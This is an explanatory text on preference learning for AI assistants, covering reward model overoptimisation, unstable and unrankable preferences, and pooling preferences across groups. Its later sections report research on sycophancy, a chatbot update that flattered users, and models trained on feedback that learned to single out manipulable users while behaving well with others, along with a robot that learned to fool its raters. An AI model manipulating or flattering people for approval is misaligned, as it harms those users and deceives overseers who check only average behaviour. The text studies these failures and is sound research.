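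Meta had to retrain its reward model frequently just to keep it useful. Nie and colleagues tested a model from September 2024 on comparisons collected in October. Its accuracy on live conversations was 50.3%, no better than guessing, compared with 60.8% on the September batch. By December, a retrained model had reached 66.9% on the newest batch without getting worse on older ones. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the chatbots, and one of the largest gains came from version 14, so there was no clear plateau. But the team was trying to increase engagement, which is a poor measure of what people want.

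Developers can also update the reward model continuously instead of in rounds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter model and simulated human choices, updating both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 choices. Their best method also selected the pairs of answers on which its reward estimates disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it produced a chatbot that performed as well as one trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Earlier continuous methods had improved for a while and then collapsed, so fresh comparisons alone do not guarantee stability. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. They extrapolate a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices.

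### What retraining cannot repair

All these experiments with simulated judges treat the judge's verdict as the truth. If real raters share a mistake, the model learns it more thoroughly from further comparisons. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to convince the people watching. Showing the same video to more people would not have helped, though a second camera might have.

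Some outcomes are hard to judge by sight. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for strong twisting forces from their robot tasks because people could not see those forces in a video. A robot trained only on people's comparisons of such videos could look graceful while wearing out its joints. With human feedback, their program also never learned to pass the first level of the game Qbert, and they suspect that the short clips confused the raters.

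As AI systems take on harder work, Asghari and colleagues expect their answers to become too complex for people to compare unaided. One suggestion is to have an AI system explain why one answer is better, so that a person only has to check the explanation. This could help if the explanation is easier to check than the answers, but it could also mislead people if the system learns to write explanations that are convincing but wrong.

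Retraining also tends to correct overestimates more easily than underestimates. If the assistant overrates a ground-floor flat, it shows Ana the flat, she turns it down, and retraining lowers the score. If it underrates ground-floor flats in general, it never shows her one, so she never gets to say that she would love a garden. Its recommendations may still look excellent because she likes most of the flats she sees.

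The same gap can appear in chatbot training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the standard cycle relies on the chatbot's randomness to produce the answers that people compare. Suppose a chatbot writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts. A round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so the chance that this kind appears at all is only 18%. If training then makes it rarer, the next round is less likely to show that people would have preferred it.

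A system can reduce this problem by asking people about options it is unsure of. Asghari and colleagues generate 16 answers to each request, score them with 100 slightly different versions of the reward model, and show people the pair on which the versions disagree most. But the method can only choose among the 16 answers the chatbot wrote. To find out about other answers, developers have to get them from elsewhere, such as different models, people's suggestions or random changes to the search.

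### Partial remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train several reward models and give an answer less credit when their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the combined score was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the last two methods showed no overoptimisation even with 25% of the labels wrong, while the plain average did. In reinforcement learning, the last two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence.

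Running several models takes extra time and memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by letting the models share most of their network and differ only in the final layer, and reports that this works as well as a full ensemble. In the retraining experiments by Wolf and colleagues, averaging reward models from different rounds added little when the models had 70 million parameters, but combining them helped more at 160 million.

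The more basic limit is that similar models make similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement can reveal errors peculiar to one judge but not an error that all of them share. In the example of 1,000 flats, the flat ranked highest by one model is worth 2.3. Averaging ten models with independent errors would raise that to 3.1, close to the 3.2 from a perfect model. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reach only 2.6, and adding more, however many, would barely improve on that.

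Another common remedy is a penalty for straying from the system's original behaviour, usually measured by KL divergence. The penalty limits the benefits of optimisation as well as the harm. In Gao's experiments, it had the same effect on true score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty also offers little protection against errors with very heavy tails. If the model mistakenly gives one worthless answer a score of 10,000, and training raises that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10, while KL divergence rises by only about 0.006.

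Chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, rises by about 1 in the same example because it squares the new probability before dividing by the old one. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robots that plan by searching for high scores, cites earlier work showing that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. The paper also derives a test for when a planner should not search at all.

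Developers can also lower the scores of answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the system lowers the answer's score. In the paper's tests, results kept improving as the system chose from more answers, whereas with ordinary best-of-*n* sampling they improved and then got worse. It is hard to decide how much to subtract. The paper criticises earlier cautious methods for rejecting answers that were slightly unusual but better.

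A coarser score gives a system less to exploit. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a fixed network's estimate of whether an answer was correct as the reward. Rewarding the exact estimate produced larger gains at first, but performance later declined as the system exploited the network's length bias. Converting the estimate to a yes or no kept training stable, though performance peaked lower. Over 310 steps, the network's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no significant decline. So a fixed model does not always fail under optimisation, at least for tasks with a correct answer. If the assistant used a yes/no score to choose between flats, it would have hundreds of acceptable flats and no way to rank them.

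Caution also slows learning. If the assistant marks down every unfamiliar flat, Ana sees only familiar kinds, and its underestimates last even longer. *Goodhart in the Planner* describes a robot-planning method designed to be optimistic when it collects comparisons. Ana's assistant could partly avoid the problem in the same way, by including an unfamiliar flat or two among those it shows her, while still using cautious scores for any flat it reserves without asking.

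## Unsettled preferences and preferences the system changes

An assistant that updates on Ana's answers assumes that she already has a definite ranking of the flats when it asks. It allows for mistakes in her answers but treats the ranking itself as fixed. Psychologists, philosophers and some AI researchers doubt that assumption. Ana may work out a preference only when someone asks for it, she may have no ranking of some options, and her preferences may change, sometimes because of what the assistant does.

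### Preferences built while answering

Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone with a fixed preference should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

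Most of the students (83%) never made the opposite reversal, whereas carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions. The students also rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept, so they were not indifferent.

Those bets were imaginary, but the effect persisted with real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), 44 people, seven of them Las Vegas dealers, played with their own money in a casino in the city. When players had chosen the safe bet, they priced the risky one higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%). When they had chosen the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher in 25 of 255 cases (10%).

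Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The casino game also included bets that players could expect to lose money on, where the natural starting point is the possible loss. Players chose the bet with the larger possible loss in 112 cases, and in 85 of those they later gave it a worse price than the other bet. A taste for gambling could explain high prices for good bets, but it would have made this result less likely.

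Some preference models learn from questions that ask people to choose between options, and others from questions that ask how much they value each one. Reward models use comparisons, while health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up for better health. If Ana's assistant asks which of two flats she would rather have, and then what rent she would pay for each, it may learn two different rankings. More answers of either kind would make it more confident in one ranking without resolving the disagreement between them.

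Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, explains such effects by the order of people's thoughts. A person judging an object asks herself a series of questions, such as why she would want to own it and why she would not. The earlier question brings more reasons to mind, and those reasons make it harder to think of others. Sellers tend to begin with reasons for owning the object and buyers with reasons against, which would explain why people demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every favourable thought came first, sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the researchers had people think in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

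Similar gaps appear when people judge AI assistants. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries described in a survey what they wanted from an AI system, then talked to chatbots. Each participant wrote an opening message and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (*PRISM-X*, 2026). The preferences they showed in conversation differed from those they had stated beforehand. In the 7,978 conversations analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a person's ratings of the answers to one message typically spanned 52 points out of 100, so people were not just indifferent between the answers.

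General and specific questions may bring up different concerns. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in the PRISM survey and in HelpSteer 2, a dataset in which people explained why they preferred one chatbot answer to another. Tone came up in 25.5% of the survey records but only 3.6% of the explanations, and fairness in 11.5% and 0.7%. Directness came up less often in the survey records (8.3%) than in the explanations (14.2%). Different people wrote the survey responses and the explanations, so the comparison does not show anyone contradicting herself. Someone who cares a great deal about fairness may also have no reason to mention it when rating a recipe.

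*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the answers developers collect often represent no real preference. The gambling experiments support a weaker conclusion. Their bets were nearly equal in value, but one offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize, so the way the question was asked could determine the answer. Hardly anyone would reverse a preference for winning $16 over winning $4. Ana's choice between a short commute and more space is closer to the bets in the experiments.

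### Averaging answers or asking people to reflect

One response is to ask the same question in several ways and average the answers. This works well for effects that have a natural opposite. If people favour whichever flat they see first, the assistant can show each flat first half the time.

Choices and prices have no such natural balance. Suppose Ana picks A over B in 80% of direct comparisons, but names a higher rent for A only 30% of the time. Equal weights give 55%, and three comparisons for every price give 67.5%, so the result depends on the designer's mix of questions. Averaging also hides that Ana clearly leans toward A when comparing and toward B when naming rents. A model that reports 55% makes her seem to have hardly any preference.

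A second response is to predict what Ana would say after thinking it over. The assistant could show her that her choices and her rents conflict, and ask which she stands by. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest treating many apparent mistakes as the result of limited time and mental effort, and giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. They also propose modelling how a person builds a preference. In their account, she judges the options by each of her values, weighs those judgements against one another where she can, and then decides. A model that included Ana's reason for wanting space, which is to let her sister visit, might predict her view of a small flat in a building with a guest room. A model based only on floor area would get this wrong.

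Careful thought does not always remove the conflict. In a third experiment from 1971, 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they had chosen the safe bet, they still priced the risky one higher 56% of the time. But the experimenter reminded them only of earlier answers to the same question, so the study does not show what they would have done if they had seen their choices and prices side by side. If query theory is right, a careful judgement could also depend on which reasons a person considers first.

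### Rules in place of observed behaviour

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, cite the PRISM result as a reason to rely less on observed behaviour. They would rather developers train AI systems to follow axioms, meaning explicit rules that people agree on in advance. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating rules for rational choice but rather bad at following them.

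Their main example is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. Many people who accept this rule still break it, especially when there are many options. In their view, a system that copies this behaviour imitates people's confusion instead of serving people's interests. More data would not fix this problem or several others. For example, if people who refuse to take part in a survey differ from those who agree to, a larger survey has the same bias.

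A program can build transitivity into its questioning. After each answer, it works out every other preference that follows from the answers so far and asks only about the remaining pairs, so the final ranking can't be circular.

But this method can hide a conflict without resolving it. Suppose Ana would say that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the program asks about the first two pairs, it infers that she prefers A to C and ranks A first. If it asks about the last two, it ranks B first, and if it asks about the first and last, it ranks C first. The rule always produces a consistent ranking, but that ranking depends on the order of the questions.

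Rodemann and colleagues also compare two methods of choosing each word when the language model GPT-2 XL writes a text. A score for resemblance to human writing favoured the first method, while a score for coherence and variety, which they count as rule-based, favoured the second. Human evaluators preferred the second method for coherence 66% of the time. This is evidence for the rule-based score on that task, but deciding between the scores still required observed human judgements. The result is only weak evidence about models trained on people's comparisons, because the other score measured resemblance to human text.

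Transitivity only requires that Ana not contradict herself. A utility function also requires completeness, which means that she must have a view on every pair of options. Many philosophers doubt that even a perfectly rational person would meet this second requirement.

### When neither option is better

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks readers to imagine a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better than the philosophical one. To many people it does not. The general argument, known as the small-improvement argument, runs as follows:

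1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

Chang uses a choice between coffee and jasmine tea to answer the objection that one career is better and we don't know which. You may judge that neither drink tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. You have tasted both, and nobody is better placed to say which you like more, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The reply is weaker for careers, because people often are missing facts about them. Chang answers that a hiring committee can study two candidates thoroughly and have positive evidence that neither is more talented, which is different from having no evidence.

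Chang concludes that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that they are still comparable, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. A hopeless sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo and Mozart must be comparable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a rival explanation, on which "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Under either explanation, a preference model faces much the same practical problem, because no single ranking describes the person.

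Suppose Ana is also considering a flat by the sea near her mother and one in the city near her friends, and she cannot rank them. The landlord of the seaside flat then takes €10 off the monthly rent. She prefers the seaside flat at the lower rent to the same flat at the original rent, but she still cannot rank it against the city flat.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this. If Ana picks each of the original flats half the time, the model must assign them equal utilities. The cheaper seaside flat then has the same utility advantage over both, so the model predicts that she is equally likely to choose it over either one. But she would choose it over the original seaside flat almost every time and over the city flat about half the time. An assistant could look for this pattern in her answers, but the pattern alone cannot show whether she has no ranking or has one she struggles to find,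 because people also answer erratically when two options are very different and hard to compare.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise when a person cannot rank her options. An agent that combines several objectives into one score will always find a winner or a tie. An agent that lists the Pareto-optimal options avoids choosing between them, but its list doesn't distinguish options a person cannot rank from options she finds equal, or even from options she ranks easily.

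### A model that can answer "no ranking"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several ways to change the preference model to allow for this, including giving each option a range of utilities or a separate score for each value. In one simple version, the model keeps a range of weights that Ana accepts as reasonable, and ranks one flat above another only if the first scores higher at every weight in the range.

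Suppose the seaside flat scores 0.9 for family and 0.3 for friends, and the city flat scores 0.3 for family and 0.9 for friends. Ana accepts any weight *w* on family from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on friends. The lower rent adds 0.02.

| Flat | Utility | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 0.3 + 0.6*w* | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Seaside, €10 cheaper | 0.32 + 0.6*w* | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| City | 0.9 − 0.6*w* | 0.54 to 0.66 |

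The cheaper seaside flat beats the more expensive one at every weight. It beats the city flat only if *w* is above about 0.48, so the model leaves those two unranked, as Ana does. An assistant that treated the range as ordinary uncertainty would average over it. With every weight equally likely, it would score the cheaper seaside flat 0.62 and the city flat 0.60, and would choose where Ana lives because of a €10 discount. It might also keep asking her for the correct weight, although there isn't one.

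A model that can output "no ranking" still needs a rule for what to do next. For a decision as big as Ana's choice of flat, the assistant should explain the trade-off and leave the choice to her. For a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine. Repeated choices need more care. If Ana starts with the cheaper seaside flat, swaps it for the city flat and then swaps that for the more expensive seaside flat, she never accepts a flat she ranks below the one she gives up, yet she ends up €10 a month worse off. The assistant can prevent this by remembering what she has given up and refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse.

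A single score becomes less useful as it covers a wider range of choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept one for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality, but they object to using one for everything a person values.

### Letting old answers fade

Even a complete ranking can go out of date. Suppose yesterday's session left the assistant 90% sure that Ana is commute-first, and that people like her switch type between sessions with probability 0.1. Today's probability is the chance that she was commute-first and stayed so, plus the chance that she was space-first and switched:

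0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Each further session without an answer brings the probability closer to 0.5. After *n* sessions it is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ, which first falls below 0.625 after the sixth session. The assistant should then stop recommending Flat A and go back to C, the compromise.

Allowing for change also keeps the assistant from becoming overconfident. If Ana gives the same answer every session, and each answer is 90% reliable, the assistant's probability for the type that answer suggests levels off at about 0.99. One contrary answer then lowers it to about 0.47. An assistant that assumed her type never changed would need as many contrary answers as it had received consistent ones to return to 50/50. The right rate of fading varies by preference, since Ana's views on commuting may change when she changes jobs, while her dislike of noise may last for life.

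The calculation treats all changes in Ana's preferences alike, as things that happen to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several kinds. Some changes come from learning, as when she finds out that the trains are unreliable. A system can handle these by predicting her informed preferences. Other changes leave her no better informed. She may take up gardening on purpose, drift into new tastes, or come to like a cramped flat because she has given up hope of a larger one. In these cases, knowing more facts would not show whether her old or new preferences should count.

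### Systems that gain by changing the person

The assistant's own actions can change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences can succeed by shaping what people want.

Suppose Ana is commute-first, and the assistant's reward is the rating she will give her flat at the end of the year. The assistant could keep looking for Flat A, with a 60% chance of success, and settle for Flat B if it fails. Or it could sign for Flat B at once and keep sending her articles about gardens and home offices, with an 80% chance of making her space-first.

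| Whose preferences count | Keep looking for A | Sign for B and persuade her |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's now | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Ana's at the end of the year | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The reward favours persuasion, and the assistant can learn to persuade Ana without planning to manipulate her or even having a concept of manipulation. If developers train the assistant by trial and error on many tenants, training will strengthen whatever behaviour came before high ratings. A more accurate preference model would not prevent this, because Ana's high rating at the end of the year would be sincere.

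### Which Ana should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's reward function as part of the state of the world, so the system's actions can change it. They show that common training methods, which assume fixed preferences, can implicitly reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They then compare eight ways to define what the system should aim for.

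Judging by Ana's earlier preferences removes the reward for persuasion shown in the table. But if she has a child and decides, without prompting, that space matters more, the assistant would still choose flats by her earlier preferences. Judging by her later preferences would respect that decision, but it would also reward the campaign of articles.

The assistant could also use the preferences Ana would have developed without it. That rules out the campaign and allows for the child. However, nobody can observe what those preferences would have been, and this standard ignores changes she is glad of, such as discovering a love of gardening in a flat the assistant found. The assistant could instead act only when both the earlier and the later Ana would approve. This is safer, but it could rule out much useful help, because people often benefit from experiences they would once have refused.

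Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight definitions either risk encouraging unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. They find that rewarding a system over a shorter period can partly help. An assistant rewarded only for Ana's reaction today has little incentive to spend a year changing her tastes, but it can still change them by accident, and it has a strong incentive to please her now.

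Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider treating a person's successive selves as a group and combining their preferences. Someone would then have to decide how much weight each self gets, and a person planning her own life is not much like a group making a joint decision. The designer still has to make a moral judgement about which changes in Ana's preferences are legitimate, and cannot settle that from data on her preferences alone.

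### Evidence on flattery and influence

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is often the easiest way for a chatbot to win approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial suggested that users liked it.

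In Naveed and Fain's 2026 experiment, the most agreeable assistant received the higher rating for respect, which also suggests that approval is a poor safeguard. Such results show that flattery appeals to preferences people already have, but not whether it also changes those preferences.

There is some evidence that it does, at least for a while. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. According to its title, the 2026 study in which people chose between three assistants found that sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying". If that effect lasts, using such an assistant would make friends less appealing,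 and so make the assistant more attractive by comparison. But these are mostly changes in attitudes and intentions, which may fade.

Training on approval can also teach a model to influence only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad answers helped in some tests but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real people may be harder to read than simulated ones, but a developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss manipulation that affected 2% of users.

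### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that it should instead follow norms suited to its role, much as people expect certain conduct from a doctor or letting agent regardless of what a client wants. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about a person's preferences, leaves hard choices to her, and gives her deeper values priority over a passing request. It lets those values change without manipulating them, and it refuses to harm others on her behalf.

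They argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare chatbot answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The reward model therefore learns a standard for good answers, even though its developers describe it as a model of human preferences.

A norm against manipulation would rule out the campaign of articles about gardens without settling which version of Ana's preferences counts. It would also apply to users who enjoy being flattered. But developers would probably teach the norm through human judgements, which can depend on how questions are worded and ordered. A system can also overoptimise a learned norm, for instance by finding forms of pressure that raters do not recognise as manipulation.

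The norm also has to separate persuasion from honest advice, which is the same difficult problem as separating legitimate from illegitimate change. If Flat B has a garden and Ana has never had one, a good assistant should probably mention the garden, even though seeing it might change what she wants. Sending her an article about gardens every morning for a year goes too far. People may disagree about cases in between, such as three enthusiastic messages in a week.

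An assistant that follows role-based norms still needs a preference model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it must learn what each user prefers, but that this is a separate task from learning how to help. A letting agent who never lies or applies pressure still can't help Ana find a flat without some idea of which ones she would like.

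## Predicting preferences across many people

Ana's choice of flat mainly affects Ana, but once she moves in, she will share some decisions with her neighbours, such as whether the landlord should open a bar on the ground floor. A system can predict what a group wants in two ways. It can train a single model on everyone's answers, as developers of AI assistants usually do with reward models, or it can model each person separately, predict how each would vote, and combine the predicted votes.

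### What a pooled model hides

Suppose the building has 100 residents. For 55 of them the bar would be a small convenience, with a utility of +1 compared with no bar. The other 45 would lie awake most nights, and for them it has a utility of −10. A majority prefers the bar, but its average utility is

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−10) = −3.95

If each resident chooses between "bar" and "no bar", a pooled Bradley-Terry model gives the bar the higher score, because 55% choose it. Each answer records which option a resident prefers but not how strongly, so the model would learn the same scores if the opponents' utility were only −0.5, which would make the average utility +0.325.

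This calculation assumes that residents always choose what they prefer. If they make Bradley-Terry errors with a reliability of 1, the mild supporters often pick the option they like less and the opponents almost never do. Only 40% would then choose the bar, and the model would reject it. The pooled result can therefore depend on how often each side makes mistakes.

Averaging is difficult because it requires a common scale for different people's utilities. The same problem arose with the two possible Anas, but the residents are real people, and each side has a reason to exaggerate how strong its preferences are.

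Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a pooled model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of answers that favour it, averaged over all its rivals. Suppose the landlord could also open a café or a car park:

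| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Bar | Café | Car park |
| 45 | Café | Car park | Bar |

The bar wins 55% of answers against each rival, so its count is 55%. The café wins 45% against the bar and 100% against the car park, so its count is 72.5%. The pooled model therefore ranks the café first, although most residents prefer the bar. The car park is nobody's first choice, but without it the model would rank the bar first.

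The 55 could also get their bar by claiming to prefer the car park to the café. That would cut the café's count to 45% and raise the car park's to only 50%. So raters who understand how a pooled model works can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. A model trained on all users' pooled preferences learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts the students who need it. Pooling does less damage when people's differences are random noise of the same kind for every option, because the model then ranks options in order of average utility.

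How often people choose one option over another also does not measure how strongly they prefer it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, criticise a project that used 289 online workers' comparisons to set priorities among kidney patients. The project took weights that predicted the workers' choices and used them as measures of the benefit of treating each type of patient. If people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, treating the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

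### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, option *a* has an average score μₐ and a spread σₐ, and

P(*a* over *b*) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement in the data, so it can remain large however many answers the developers collect. To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate what share of the variation in scores comes from the options themselves. A low share suggests that something hidden is affecting the answers.

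They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies. Some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the model had no information about which instruction a rater had followed. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

The mixture also affected how models judged harmful replies. An ordinary model trained on the combined data rated the harmful reply higher 25% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The researchers then scored each reply near the bottom of its range, so that a reply lost credit if the data contained conflicting judgments about it. This reduced the figure to 13% in a version of the model that allows ranges of any shape. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary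 model.

This is only indirect evidence that the method would detect a divided public, because the hidden factor was the raters' instructions, not their own values. A wide range does not show who disagrees or how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Learning how much the bar would bother the 45 requires a different kind of question, such as what cut in rent would make up for it.

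Scoring options pessimistically would protect the residents who can't sleep, but it could also let three residents with extreme views block a bicycle shed that the other 97 want.

### Predicting each person's vote

With a separate model for each resident, the system can report that the building's residents are split 55 to 45, and they can decide which voting rule to apply. Separate models are difficult to learn, however, because each person supplies only a few answers.

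Noothigattu and colleagues used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Their program learns a model of how much features such as the number and age of the victims matter to each person, then merges these models into one summary model. When a car faces a dilemma, the program uses the summary model to predict how the population would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to choose one. The researchers intended this method only for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not determine the choice.

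Under the summary model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest typical utility is provably an acceptable winner under any rule that treats all voters equally, treats all options equally and never penalises an option for gaining support. The program can therefore pick that option without simulating a vote.

But the proof depends on merging the individual models into one summary model. The summary model describes people as varying randomly around one shared ranking, which rules out a split like the one over the bar. There, the bar wins on first choices and the café wins on the Borda count, so no summary model of this type can represent the residents. Noothigattu and colleagues report that the learning and merging steps were accurate on artificial data, but tests on such data cannot measure how much real disagreement the merging removes.

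*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) describes an attempt to predict people's choices between real policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates. The 67 proposals form 2,211 pairs, and the volunteers made 8,719 choices, about 33 each. The researchers trained six language models of the time on half the volunteers' choices and on details such as their age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details alone.

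The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule which predicts that people always choose proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. The models were also right 65–77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule cannot make a prediction.

The predictions helped most when the researchers used a small sample to estimate what the whole group wanted. They measured each proposal's popularity by the share of its comparisons that it won. Answers from 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in popularity across the full group. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. This measure of popularity resembles the Borda count, so it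 also ignores how strongly people feel.

All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a university education more accurately than people without one. Uneven errors like these can change the result of a vote. Suppose 48% of people support a proposal, and a model predicts supporters correctly 80% of the time and opponents 65% of the time. Predicted support is

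0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.35 = 0.566

so the proposal appears to win with 57%. If the model were right 75% of the time for both groups, predicted support would be 49%, and the proposal would still lose. A system that replaces votes therefore needs similar accuracy for each side, as well as high accuracy overall.

The models also sometimes changed their prediction when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. In some cases, the prediction stayed the same less than 70% of the time. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready to run such a system.

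### Generative social choice

In both projects, people compared options that somebody else had written. The process that Fish and colleagues designed writes the options too. Suppose 100 people have described their views on an issue in their own words, and the organisers want five statements that represent them. The process relies on two kinds of request to a language model, which the researchers call queries. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query writes the statement that a group of a chosen size would rate most highly. The algorithm works as follows:

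1. Ask for a statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating among the 100 people, so that at least 20 of them like it as much as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and assign it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with the other 80, until there are five statements.

A group has a complaint if there is a statement that all its members rate at or above some level, while each of them rates her assigned statement below that level. The algorithm guarantees that no group of 20 or more people has such a complaint. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those that nobody has written.

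If such a group existed, all its members would still have been waiting when the algorithm chose a statement for the first of them, so it could have chosen the statement they all wanted. It must therefore have chosen one that all 20 people assigned to it rate at least as highly, so that first member has no complaint.

However, satisfying one member is enough to meet the guarantee, so the rest of the group may still be unhappy. A minority of 15 has no guarantee. The guarantee also requires the language model to answer both kinds of query perfectly.

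To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion. They gave GPT-4o each person's written answers and their ratings of four statements, and had it predict their rating of a fifth. On a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.93. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. When the two ratings came from different people rating the same statement, it did so 83.3% of the time, so its predictions did not depend only on how popular each statement was.

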